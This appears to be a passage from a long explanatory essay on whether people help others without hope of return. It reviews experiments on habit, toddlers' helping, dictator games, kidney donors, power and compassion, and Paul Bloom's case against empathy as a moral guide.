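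Psychologists test whether a behavior is a habit by making its reward worthless. Rats learn to press a lever for sweetened water, and the experimenter then makes the water unpleasant by pairing it with a chemical that causes nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing the lever, but rats with a lot of training keep pressing it even though they no longer want the water. Inborn reactions can be even harder to change. An animal that has learned to associate a signal with food may keep approaching the signal for thousands of trials, even when approaching it prevents the food from arriving.

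Gęsiarz and Crockett compare the overtrained rats to people who give to a charity even when their gift cannot increase what it receives, as in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment. They also cite evidence that most donors will not pay to find out which charities use money well. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand found that people who had played a repeated game in which cooperation was profitable were more generous afterwards in single-round games. This looks like a habit carried over from the first game. But habits are usually tied to a particular situation, and Gęsiarz and Crockett admit that nobody knows whether a habit of kindness could spread so widely.

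According to the Stanford entry, egoism would be false if habits or inborn responses produce some of our helping. Such helping would refute the claim that self-interest lies behind everything people do, but not psychological egoism as a claim about ultimate goals, because an act without a goal is no counterexample to that claim.

Habit is a poor explanation of Batson's results. Few students can have had much practice at taking electric shocks for someone on a screen, and the goal-directed system dominates in new situations. Concerned participants also did better on the qualifying test when they thought it was hard, so they seem to have adjusted their effort to what the victim needed, which a habit or reflex would not do. Habit and instinct are more plausible explanations when there is no time to think, as when someone grabs a toddler who is stepping into the road.

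### Separating a person from a rule

A rule is harder to distinguish from concern than a habit is, because a person can use judgment in following a rule. Batson mentions an experiment by Mark Sibicky and colleagues that partly separates the two. Help would benefit the recipient at once, but half the participants learned that it might harm her in the long run. In that half, people whom the researchers had led to feel concern helped less than the others. Someone following a simple rule of helping when asked would have had no reason to hold back, but someone following the rule "do what is best for people in need" would have.

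A principle of helping people in need should apply equally to everyone in need. Batson and colleagues report that when people felt empathy for one member of a group, they gave that person more of a scarce resource, at the group's expense. People following an impartial principle would not be expected to do this, nor would people seeking the group's good. This finding is probably the best evidence that empathic concern is directed at a particular person, though it also suggests that such concern is a poor guide to fairness.

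A more direct experiment would use the method by which Frank learned what Suzie wanted. Suppose students agree to spend two hours helping Carol catch up with her course, and the researchers describe this as a fair share. Some students learn after the two hours that Carol is still behind. Others learn after one hour that she has caught up, but that they could complete their share by doing another hour of her paperwork.

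| | Carol is still behind after two hours | Carol has caught up after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| A student who wants Carol to do well | Carries on | Stops |
| A student who wants to do a fair share | Stops | Carries on |

If Batson is right, students who feel more concern for Carol should be more likely to follow the pattern in the first row. A defender of norms could reply that these students were following a rule to help until the need was over. But it is very hard to distinguish caring about Carol from following a rule that requires whatever her welfare requires, favors her over others, and applies more strongly the sorrier a student feels for her.

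### Which of these motives are non-reciprocal concern

All of these motives can lead people to help without expecting anything in return, but only some involve caring about the person they help.

| Why the person helps | What would end the help | Is it non-reciprocal concern? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the other person to be well | The other person no longer needs it | Yes |
| She wants a group to do well | Helping this person no longer benefits the group | Yes for the group, but for the person only as a member of it |
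| She wants to uphold a principle or comply with a norm | The rule no longer requires it | No |
| She has a habit of helping or reacts by instinct | The situation no longer triggers it | No |

The helper's motive may make no difference at first to the person being helped, but it matters when circumstances change. A neighbour who shops for an old man because it is her turn on the rota will stop when her turn ends, while one who is fond of him may continue.

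One motive can also lead to another. Batson and colleagues draw on Samuel and Pearl Oliner's study of people who rescued Jews in Nazi Europe. Many rescuers began by helping someone they felt compassion for, often someone they already knew. Through this they met others who needed help, and some came to care about justice for a much wider group of people.

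## Evidence on help given without hope of return

To test whether people feel non-reciprocal concern, researchers need cases in which the helper can expect neither repayment nor a better reputation. Fultz, Batson and colleagues came close to such a case when they let women secretly decline to help Janet. Other researchers have studied toddlers, people who give money anonymously, and people who donate a kidney to a stranger.

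### Toddlers who help

In experiments Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2006, 18-month-olds watched adults drop things out of reach or struggle with an obstacle. According to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, most of the children helped with at least one task, without praise or other reward. Warneken and Tomasello argued in *The roots of human altruism* (2008) that infants very likely help without concern for reciprocation or reputation.

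Warneken and Tomasello also tested what happens when helping is rewarded. Psychologists had found in 1973 that children who liked drawing drew less in their free time after drawing for a promised prize. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, 36 children picked up objects that an adult had dropped. The adult gave some children a toy cube each time, which they could drop into a machine that jingled. She praised others, and took the object from the rest without comment or reward. After a child had helped five times, the rewards and praise stopped, and the child had nine more chances to help, each of which meant leaving an attractive toy.

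On these later trials, children helped 89% of the time if they had received nothing, 81% if they had received praise, and only 53% if they had received cubes. If toddlers helped only for rewards, those who had never received one should have helped least. The rewarded children may just have been disappointed when the cubes stopped coming, but that does not explain why the others helped so much. Rewards also reduce young children's willingness to share at a cost to themselves, according to *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016).

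However, rewards can also reduce children's interest in activities they do purely for fun, such as drawing, so a toddler who loses interest after being rewarded may have enjoyed fetching things without caring much about the adult. She may also have wanted approval from the adult or her parent, who were both in the room.

In *Toddlers Help Anonymously*, Hepach, Haberl and colleagues (2016) tested whether 18-month-olds need to be seen in order to help. In the first of two experiments, 144 children could lift a handle to return a ball to an adult. For half the children, the adult had dropped the ball by accident and wanted it back. For the others, returning it was part of a game. The table shows how many lifted the handle at least once in the first two trials.

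| | Adult made eye contact | Adult was visible but ignored the child | Adult was hidden by a curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult needed help | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| Adult was playing | 71% | 58% | 38% |

Whether the adult could see them affected how often the children played, so they did notice it, but it made almost no difference to how often they helped.

In the second experiment, an adult put an object on the edge of a table when a colleague called her away, and a hidden string then made it fall. Twelve of 16 children put it back when she had left the room, compared with ten of 16 when she stayed with her back turned. Only four of 16 did so when she had made clear that she did not want the object on the table, so the children were not just tidying up. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of her leaving runs from about 19 percentage points less helping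 to 44 more, so her absence could still have reduced helping modestly.

No adult was watching these children directly, although a parent sat in the room facing away. Hepach and his co-authors call this "immediate anonymity" and distinguish it from "ultimate anonymity", in which nobody could ever find out. Ultimate anonymity would matter to someone who helped out of calculated self-interest, but few people suspect 18-month-olds of such calculation.

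More plausibly, the children may have already learned to help from praise. In *Happily Unhelpful*, parents ranked praise among the main reasons their children helped, and many praised even very young children whose help was a nuisance. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* links encouragement and praise early in the second year to more helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes the studies of children as less thorough than Batson's in excluding selfish motives, though it also describes sophisticated reputation management as doubtful in children so young. These experiments cannot show whether the children were still helping for praise.

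### What children's pupils show

Batson tested for pride by seeing whether people minded losing their chance to help. *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2012) applied the same reasoning to 36 two-year-olds. Pupils widen when people are emotionally aroused, so the researchers measured the children's pupils before and after they saw a man reaching for a can or a crayon he had dropped.

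In one study, a third of the children were allowed to help a man by picking up an object. Parents held the others back, and half of those children saw another adult pick it up. Afterwards, the pupils of children who saw nobody help had widened by an average of 11%, compared with 4% both for children who had helped and for those who had watched someone else help. Being held back cannot explain the difference, because parents also restrained the children who saw another adult help.

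This is good evidence that the children did not mainly want credit. They might instead have wanted to see an interrupted action completed, whoever was performing it. A later study, *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016), makes that less likely. Children became more aroused when one adult responded inappropriately to another's need, but not in a comparable situation where no one was in need.

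It is less clear that the children felt sorry for the adult they helped. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites an experiment in which toddlers handed things to an adult equally often whether she looked sad or neutral. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello cite contrary evidence that children of 18 and 25 months are more likely to help people they have shown concern for. Dropping a crayon may be too minor a problem to arouse much sympathy.

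The pupil measurements also fit Hobbes's account of his gift to the beggar, since a child who is bothered by seeing someone in difficulty will calm down no matter who ends the difficulty.

### Whether infants prefer helpers

Some psychologists have looked for the beginnings of kindness in infants too young to help anyone. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When offered these two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

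The result became famous, but it has been hard to repeat. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports an attempt made with detailed advice from Hamlin, in which 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. *Infants Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger attempt by ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, and the analysis included 567 of them. Of those who saw the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure was reliably different from chance.

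If about 300 infants saw the social version, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing the helper is roughly 44% to 55%. That is consistent with a slight preference for the helper, but not with one nearly as strong as in the original experiment, where 26 out of 28 infants chose the helper.

In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) say it is hard to know whether the failure reflects the infants, the particular procedure, or something else such as the pandemic. Other procedures have found a preference for helpers. In an online experiment reported in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), infants looked longer at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses in which the preference remains even when the failed replications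 are included.

Even a robust preference for helpers would be weak evidence that infants care about others without expecting anything in return. A completely selfish infant would also have good reason to prefer helpers, since it may soon need help itself.

### Anonymous gifts of money

Economists study giving among adults with the dictator game, in which one person, the "dictator", receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The stranger cannot refuse or retaliate, and the two normally never learn each other's identity. On average, dictators give between 20% and 30% of the money.

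The dictator game excludes repayment, but the stranger usually knows that somebody had money to share and decided how much to give. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) suspected that many dictators give because they think the stranger expects it. Forty students decided how to divide $10, and 27 chose to give something. Before the experimenters told the strangers about the game, they offered each dictator $9 to leave quietly. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn of the game.

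Dictators with $10 to divide could instead take $9 and leave, and the stranger would never learn of the game. Nobody who cares only about how much money each person receives should accept this offer, because a selfish dictator can keep all $10 and a generous one can keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators accepted, including nine who had planned to give. In a second experiment, some dictators played a private version, in which any gift would be added to the stranger's pay for another task without explanation. Only one of them took the $9 and left. Giving up $1 to keep the stranger from finding out had no point in this version, because the stranger would not learn of the game either way.

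Some of this generosity therefore came from a wish not to disappoint somebody, or not to look mean to someone the giver would never meet. But 18 of the original 27 givers stayed and gave. Dana and colleagues think earlier experiments exaggerated how much people care about others' welfare, but they do not deny that people sometimes do.

To remove more of the pressure to give, Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compared an ordinary game, in which even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, with one whose recipients did not know they were part of an experiment. Dictators gave about as much in both. This is some of the cleanest evidence that people will give when neither repayment nor reputation is at stake. It doesn't show that they gave out of concern, since the recipients were not in particular need and the dictators may have been following a norm of sharing.

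### Avoiding the chance to give

People can also protect themselves by not finding out what their choices do to others. In 2007, Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. Other participants saw only their own payments. Their $6 option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5, and they could find out which for free by clicking a button. About 44% did not click. Among those whose options were in fact the same as the first group's, only 38% chose the equal split.

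Someone who wanted the stranger to do well would surely have clicked to learn the consequences. Many of the people who chose fairly when they knew the consequences seem to have wanted to avoid being knowingly unfair, and staying ignorant also let them do that. The logic is the same as in Batson's experiments with an easy escape, but here many people took the escape.

A 1973 experiment by Samuel Gaertner suggests that the same thing happens outside such games. A man whose voice suggested that he was African American telephoned white liberals and conservatives, apparently by mistake. He said he had used his last dime and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

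In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) studied how shoppers avoided requests for donations at a supermarket near Boston. Before Christmas, Salvation Army volunteers rang bells beside collection kettles at one or both of the main doors. In some periods they only rang the bell, and in others they also tried to make eye contact and said "please give today".

Hardly anyone avoided a silent volunteer. When the volunteer spoke, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went in or out another way. But speaking also raised the number of givers and the amount they gave by between 45% and 69%. The researchers recorded 17,622 passings but had only 16 periods to compare, and they had overlooked a side door that some customers used. They take these problems seriously in their analysis. A later replication also found avoidance.

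Andreoni and his co-authors think that the shoppers avoided the volunteer because empathy would have made them want to give, not because they were callous. They compare these shoppers to a dieter who stays away from chocolate cake because he knows he will eat it. Shaw, Batson and Todd, who had studied a homeless man's appeal, explained why people avoid empathy in the same way.

The researchers argue that a wish to look good cannot explain the effect of speaking, because a shopper can look just as generous by giving to a silent volunteer. Giving does look equally generous either way, but refusing looks worse when the volunteer has spoken, because ignoring someone who has just spoken to you is a snub and walking past a bell is not. The researchers acknowledge that a model based on social pressure could also explain their results.

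If the dieting comparison is right, these findings show that concern has limited effects, not that it doesn't exist. A person may sincerely want to help people she meets and still arrange her day to meet few of them. The comparison fits the supermarket study better than the $9 exit game, because the strangers in that game had no sad story for participants to avoid.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

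People who donate a kidney to a stranger accept major surgery for somebody who may never learn their name. They usually volunteer without being asked, and they must go through medical and psychological screening, during which they can withdraw. They are very unlikely to be repaid. Reputation could still be a motive, since family and friends normally know about the operation and many will admire it, but donors could gain admiration in far easier ways.

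In 2014, the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 20 people who had not, while they looked at faces. The donors had a larger right amygdala, a region that responds to signs of danger and to other people's fear, and it reacted more strongly to frightened faces. People whose amygdala reacted more strongly were also better at recognising fear. Psychopathic people tend to have a smaller amygdala that reacts less to fear.

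The donors were thus unusually sensitive to a sign that someone needs help, as one would expect if concern led them to donate. But the sample was small, the researchers scanned the donors after the operation, and a person can notice fear without wanting to relieve it. An egoist might add that sensitive people have more distress of their own to escape. This explains a donation poorly, because the donor never has to see the patient and could avoid the distress by thinking about something else during the months of preparation.

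Marsh's group has also measured how quickly donors' generosity falls as the recipient becomes more distant. Participants imagine a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them at number 1 to a near stranger at number 100. They then choose between keeping a sum for themselves and sharing with someone at a given place on the list. For most people, the amount $v$ that they will give up for person number $N$ roughly follows the curve

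$$v=\frac{V}{1+kN},$$

where $V$ is what they would give up for someone at no distance at all and $k$ measures how steeply their generosity declines. With a $k$ of 0.05, a person would give up 95% of $V$ for the closest person on the list but only 17% for the hundredth. With a $k$ of 0.01, the figures would be 99% and 50%.

Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues reported in 2017 that as recipients become more socially distant, generosity falls much more slowly among kidney donors than among other people. The difference is greatest for strangers, who are the least likely to return a favour, so it is hard to explain as an investment in future help. The donors could feel concern for a wider range of people than is usual, or they could hold a principle that everyone counts equally.

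Shawn Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues (2023) used brain imaging to test whether donors have to overcome selfish impulses when they share with strangers, or just value strangers' welfare more. Activity in brain regions that represent value favoured the second explanation. This counts somewhat against the idea that donors force themselves to do their duty, though a person who has lived by a principle for years may no longer find it an effort.

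### Telling motives apart in the brain

Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and colleagues took a more direct approach in *The Brain's Functional Network Architecture Reveals Human Motives* (*Science*, 2016). They wanted to have people make the same gift for different reasons and see whether those reasons left different traces in the brain.

One group of participants watched a partner receive painful shocks, which was meant to induce empathy. In the other group, the partner gave up money to spare the participant from shocks, which was meant to make the participant want to reciprocate. Both groups then divided money between themselves and the partner while in a brain scanner. The researchers focused on three regions: the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, which are both active when people see others in pain, and the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward.

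How active these regions were did not reveal which group a person belonged to. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each region influenced the others. When people gave out of empathy, the main influence ran from the cingulate cortex to the insula. When they gave in return for kindness, the insula also strongly influenced the cingulate cortex, and it influenced the striatum even more strongly. A computer program could identify the induced motive from these patterns with high accuracy.

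So two people who make the same gift can differ in a way that their behaviour doesn't show, which is what everyone in the egoism debate has assumed. It is less certain that the patterns reflect motives. One group had just seen somebody in pain and the other had just been spared pain, so the program may have picked up some lasting effect of that difference, such as relief or gratitude.

"Reciprocity" here means repaying a kindness already received, not hoping for a return, so the experiment did not compare concern for the partner with calculation of future benefit. It also cannot show whether the empathic givers ultimately wanted their partner to be better off or wanted to feel better themselves. To train a program to recognise that difference, researchers would need some people already known to be altruists and others known to be egoists, and identifying them would require settling the debate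 first.

People who were mostly selfish to begin with gave more after the empathy induction but not after receiving a kindness. If this result holds up, empathy can lead some people to give when a sense of debt does not.

### Power and compassion

Powerful people depend less on the goodwill of others, so they offer another test of whether concern for others depends on expecting something in return. The same question could also be asked about powerful AI systems. In the best-known study, published in 2008, Gerben van Kleef, Dacher Keltner and colleagues had pairs of students tell each other about something that had caused them great suffering. Those who reported a greater general sense of power felt less distress and less compassion while listening, and showed physiological signs of controlling their emotions.

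Students with a greater sense of power understood what their partner was feeling as well as anyone else did, but they were less interested in getting to know their partner. The researchers therefore attributed the difference in compassion to motivation. If they are right, some ordinary compassion may depend on wanting a relationship with the other person, and so would not be entirely without hope of return.

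But the researchers measured how powerful the students felt and did not give anyone power. People who are less moved by others may come to feel more powerful, or a trait such as self-confidence may affect both. An undergraduate who feels influential among her friends is also in a very different position from a person who controls other people's livelihoods.

Related findings are mixed. In 2010, Paul Piff and colleagues reported that people of lower social class were more generous, and offered an explanation similar to van Kleef's, that people with fewer resources depend more on one another. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues tested this in 2015 with large representative surveys from several countries and mostly found the opposite, that people of higher class were more likely to donate and volunteer. Two preregistered replications of Piff's work, published in 2020, also did not find the effect.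 Class is not the same as power, but these results are a reason not to rely heavily on one study of student conversations.

Experiments that assign power suggest that its effect depends on the person. In a study reported in 2001, Serena Chen and colleagues seated some students in a professor's chair and others in a visitor's chair, then let them choose how much of a tedious job to leave for someone else. In the professor's chair, students who tended to keep track of favours left more for the other person, while those who usually attended to other people's needs took on more themselves.

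## Bloom's case against empathy as a moral guide

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy often leads people who sincerely want to help to choose the wrong people, or to neglect others who need help more. He made this case in essays from 2013 onwards and in a book, *Against Empathy: The Case for Rational Compassion* (2016). Bloom accepts that people can care about others, so he is not defending psychological egoism. He asks what should decide whom they help and how.

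### What Bloom opposes

In his *Boston Review* essay *Against Empathy*, Bloom (2014) argued against emotional empathy, which he defined as experiencing the world as one thinks other people do. He distinguished it from "cognitive empathy", or working out what others think and want, and from compassion, which he described as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others" (quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*). In Guernica's *The Trouble with Empathy*, he said that some people use "empathy" to mean everything good, and that he is in favour of all those things.

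He also makes an exception for private life. In a 2013 *New Yorker* piece, excerpted by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, he wrote that empathy may be essential to intimate relationships and that nobody would deny that parents should feel it for their children. He objected to using it to guide policy. In *Empathy Anger and Richness of Life*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2017) describes Bloom's case as mainly practical and less absolute than its slogans.

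*Empathy Probably a Good Thing* (Current Affairs, 2017) objected that Bloom isn't really against empathy, despite his title. He still wrestles with that choice of title, according to *Paul Bloom on Empathy* (Social Science Bites, 2026).

Bloom's definition of empathy also affects which evidence supports him. He does not argue against what he calls compassion, which is very close to Batson's empathic concern. But several of the experiments that seem to support him raised or measured concern, not shared feeling, so any bias they reveal may also affect compassion.

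### A child on a waiting list

In *Against Empathy*, Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it makes one person's suffering vivid and leaves everyone else's unnoticed. An experiment by Batson himself illustrates the point.

In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson and colleagues (1995) had participants listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on the waiting list of a charity that could make her life more comfortable. Participants could move her into a group that would get help immediately, but children ahead of her, who needed help more or had waited longer, would then have to wait. About a third of the participants who had tried to listen objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

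In the other experiment, participants assigned one worker a task with pleasant consequences and another a task with unpleasant ones. Those who felt empathy for one of the workers were more likely to favour that person instead of using a fair method. They still rated favouritism as less fair and less moral, as other participants did. Batson's group concluded that altruism and the desire to be just are separate motives that sometimes conflict.

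The result is more worrying because people given no instructions usually feel about as much concern as those who imagine another's feelings, so ordinary listeners might treat Sheri more like the participants who imagined her feelings than like the first group. But it is as much a problem for Bloom's alternative as for empathy, because the researchers had set out to raise empathic concern. Bloom can reply that compassion guided by reason would have left Sheri in her place. But the participants in the task experiment could reason well enough to see what was fair, and some still acted otherwise.

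### One victim or thousands

Bloom calls empathy narrow and insensitive to numbers because a person can imagine one child's fear but can't do the same for each of a thousand children. Psychologists have studied a related tendency, the identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more to one particular victim than to many anonymous ones. The standard example is "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received more than $700,000 in donations.

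In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested the effect with real money. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about starvation in Africa, while others had a picture and a short description of one little girl. Half the participants first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The table shows the average gifts.

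| | Facts about starvation | One little girl |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. The average gift across both letters fell from $2.00 to $1.31. If reflection generally works this way, it removes the bias Bloom criticizes without helping the people he thinks empathy neglects.

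The study gives only weak support to the idea that stronger feelings caused the larger gifts. Participants' ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, among other reactions, did not differ reliably between the two letters. In an earlier experiment, Small and Loewenstein asked for money to house a needy family. People gave more when they read that the family "has been selected" than when they read that it "will be selected". Nobody learned which family it was, so it would have been hard for donors to share its feelings.

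Later research has cast doubt on the effect itself. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave. We can convert this into a difference in standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size:

$$d=\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}=\frac{2\times 0.05}{\sqrt{1-0.05^2}}\approx 0.10.$$

Gifts in the Pennsylvania study had a standard deviation of about $2, so an effect of this size would be about 20 cents. Small and colleagues found a difference of $1.66.

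When Maier, Wong and Feldman corrected Lee and Feeley's data for publication bias, the correlation fell to 0.002, which would be worth less than a cent. They also tried to replicate the experiment with the little girl. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, records the attempt as a failure, with an estimated effect of zero. This result weakens the evidence that reflection makes people less generous, because the lesson's only effect in the original study was to remove the extra gifts to the girl.

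Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that people offered more for one identified child who needed expensive treatment than for a group of eight. When other researchers repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans, they found no reliable difference. That result counts against the idea that people prefer a single victim, but it fits Bloom's more basic complaint that empathy is insensitive to numbers. The same $500,000 would save either one child or all eight, so a donor who cared about the number of lives saved had more reason to give to the eight. Participants' ratings of sympathy and compassion did not reliably depend on the number of children either, so compassion seems to have been no more sensitive to numbers than empathy.

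### Fans of the same team

Bloom also objects that people empathise more readily with those who are attractive, who look like them, or who share their ethnic or national background. Hein, Silani and colleagues, including Batson, studied such favouritism among football fans in *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences* (2010).

In the experiment, as Big Think describes it, sixteen men from a fan club in Zurich each lay in a brain scanner while a fan of their own team or of its main rival received painful shocks. They could take half of the other man's shock, watch a football video, or refuse to help and watch him suffer. The men offered to share the pain more often with a fellow fan than with a rival, though the difference was not huge. They chose to watch the other man suffer in only nine of 144 decisions.

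The men's reported concern and activity in their anterior insula, a region that responds to other people's pain, best predicted whether they helped a fellow fan. How negatively they judged a rival and activity in their nucleus accumbens best predicted whether they refused to help him.

This only partly fits Bloom's argument. Empathy seemed to help fellow fans more than rivals, but dislike of the rivals also seems to have played a part, and feeling less empathy for one's own side would not necessarily reduce that dislike. The sample was also very small. With 16 men, a correlation of 0.5 between brain activity and helping would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.8.

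*The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* combined results from many brain studies. When people empathised with members of their own group, the consistently more active region was in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is often involved in thinking about other people's minds, rather than in the insula. Some of the bias may therefore come from how people think about outsiders rather than how readily they share outsiders' pain. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) likewise cites evidence that empathic biases often reflect wider social attitudes.

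### Whether empathy exhausts helpers

A nurse who shared every patient's pain would soon be miserable, and perhaps less useful. Bloom thinks compassion is less exhausting than empathy, and cites research by the neuroscientists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer.

Klimecki and colleagues (2013), in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, trained a group of women first to share other people's suffering and then to feel compassion. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that the 25 women in this group took a six-hour course in each skill and practised at home, while another 28 women learned memory techniques instead.

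The women watched videos of people suffering. After the empathy training, they reported more negative feelings, and activity increased in the anterior insula and a nearby region associated with empathy for pain. Compassion training reversed the increase in negative feelings and led the women to report more positive ones. It also increased activity in other brain regions, including some involved in reward.

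In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, Singer (2025) argues that "compassion fatigue" is the wrong name for the exhaustion common among people in caring professions, and prefers "empathic distress fatigue". On her account, empathy is usually the first response to suffering and is healthy in itself, but it can turn into distress when people stop distinguishing themselves from the sufferer.

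This research fits Bloom's argument better than the studies of partiality, because it separates shared feeling from compassion. But the researchers did not assign the women to groups at random, and every woman in the first group learned empathy before compassion. The women may have improved partly because they got used to the videos or knew that a compassion course is supposed to make people feel warm. The study also measured feelings over a short period, not burnout among people who care for others every day.

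In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) tried to address the problem of expectations. They randomly assigned 57 people to four weeks of compassion meditation or to one of two comparison groups. One comparison group received a placebo that the researchers presented as oxytocin, a hormone that would supposedly increase their compassion. Meditation increased activity in one of the reward-related regions that Klimecki's group had found, but the researchers concluded that placebo effects partly explained the change.

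Compassion and shared feeling may also be less separate in the brain than Singer's account suggests. Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, played sounds of distress to people meditating on compassion. The insula responded more strongly in expert meditators than in novices. In *Caring is Costly*, people without special training found compassion more mentally taxing than empathy. Compassion may be easier to sustain than empathy only for people who have practised it.

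### Hot sauce for a rival

Feeling for a victim can also make people want to hurt someone else. Bloom argues that politicians use sympathy for victims to win support for wars and harsh punishments. In a 2015 article for *The Atlantic*, he cited *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (Buffone and Poulin, 2014) as evidence that empathy can lead to aggression even against someone who has done nothing wrong.

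In the main experiment, 162 students read a letter supposedly from another student who was short of money and was either scared or untroubled by it. Some participants imagined the writer's feelings, while others read objectively. They then learned that the writer would compete against a third student for $20 in a math contest, and chose how much painfully hot sauce that third student would have to eat.

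The psychologist Tom Farsides reports the averages in *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?* (The Altruism Option, 2015). The scale probably ran from 1 (no sauce) to 7 (three teaspoons).

| | Writer untroubled | Writer scared |
|---|---|---|
| Read objectively | 4.64 | 3.57 |
| Imagined the writer's feelings | 3.91 | 4.70 |

Buffone and Poulin emphasise the right-hand column, where participants who imagined the writer's feelings gave more sauce. But Farsides points out that these participants gave hardly more than the objective readers of the untroubled letter. Participants who imagined the untroubled writer's feelings gave less sauce than those objective readers, and their low figure of 3.57 contributes at least as much to the pattern as the high figure of 4.70.

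Giving sauce may not have been aggressive either. The researchers had told participants that the study was about how pain affects mental performance, so anyone who wanted to cooperate had to give some. A participant might also have wanted to improve the writer's chances of winning without meaning to hurt the competitor. This would be the same sort of partiality as moving Sheri up the waiting list.

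In the other study, 69 students recalled a conflict involving someone they cared about. The measure of aggression was the number of ways they had confronted the other party, which could include speaking to that person or going to the police. Students who felt more empathy were not reliably more aggressive when the conflict had seriously hurt their friend, and they were less aggressive when it had done little harm.

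Both studies are weak evidence that empathy causes unprovoked aggression, and neither separates emotional empathy from compassion. The first measured how sympathetic, tender and compassionate people had felt, much as Batson does. According to Medical News Today, Poulin said that "empathic concern, or compassion" can predict aggression on behalf of people in need. If he is right, Bloom's objection to empathy also applies to compassion, the motive he prefers.

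### Compassion guided by reason

Bloom wants people to care about others in a more detached way and to use reason to decide how to help. A donor who follows his advice would compare what different charities achieve rather than give to the one with the saddest photograph. This approach resembles effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good.

In Bloom's view, compassion provides the motive to help, and reasoning directs it. His proposal therefore avoids the objection that reason alone doesn't move anyone to act, which Hume believed and the smaller gifts after the lesson in Pennsylvania seem to illustrate. But it depends on whether people can feel compassion, and act on it, without sharing the other person's feelings.

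People can clearly sometimes care about someone without sharing that person's feelings, since they feel sorry for an accident victim who is unconscious. It is harder to say whether someone who never shared other people's feelings could care about them at all.

Psychopathy seems to be evidence that people need empathy to behave morally. According to Singer, psychopathic people understand what others are thinking but are less inclined to empathise. Bloom replies that psychopaths have other problems, such as poor self-control and shallow emotions, which could explain their behaviour. He also cites a 2014 meta-analysis by David Vachon and colleagues, in which differences in empathy accounted for only about 1% of the differences in aggression between people.

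These are good reasons not to blame a lack of empathy for everything psychopaths do, but they do not show that compassion can develop without empathy, since psychopaths usually lack both. To support Bloom's premise directly, researchers would need to find people who have never shared others' feelings but care a great deal about other people.

People born unable to feel pain are a partial example. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that 12 such patients tended to underestimate how much an injury would hurt when they could not see the victim's face or hear a cry. They judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. A person can therefore recognise a kind of suffering without having felt it, but may misjudge how bad it is when there are few clues. This gives some support to critics who argue that people need shared experience as well as reason to know what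 matters. But the patients had felt fear and sadness, so they had some experience of suffering to draw on.

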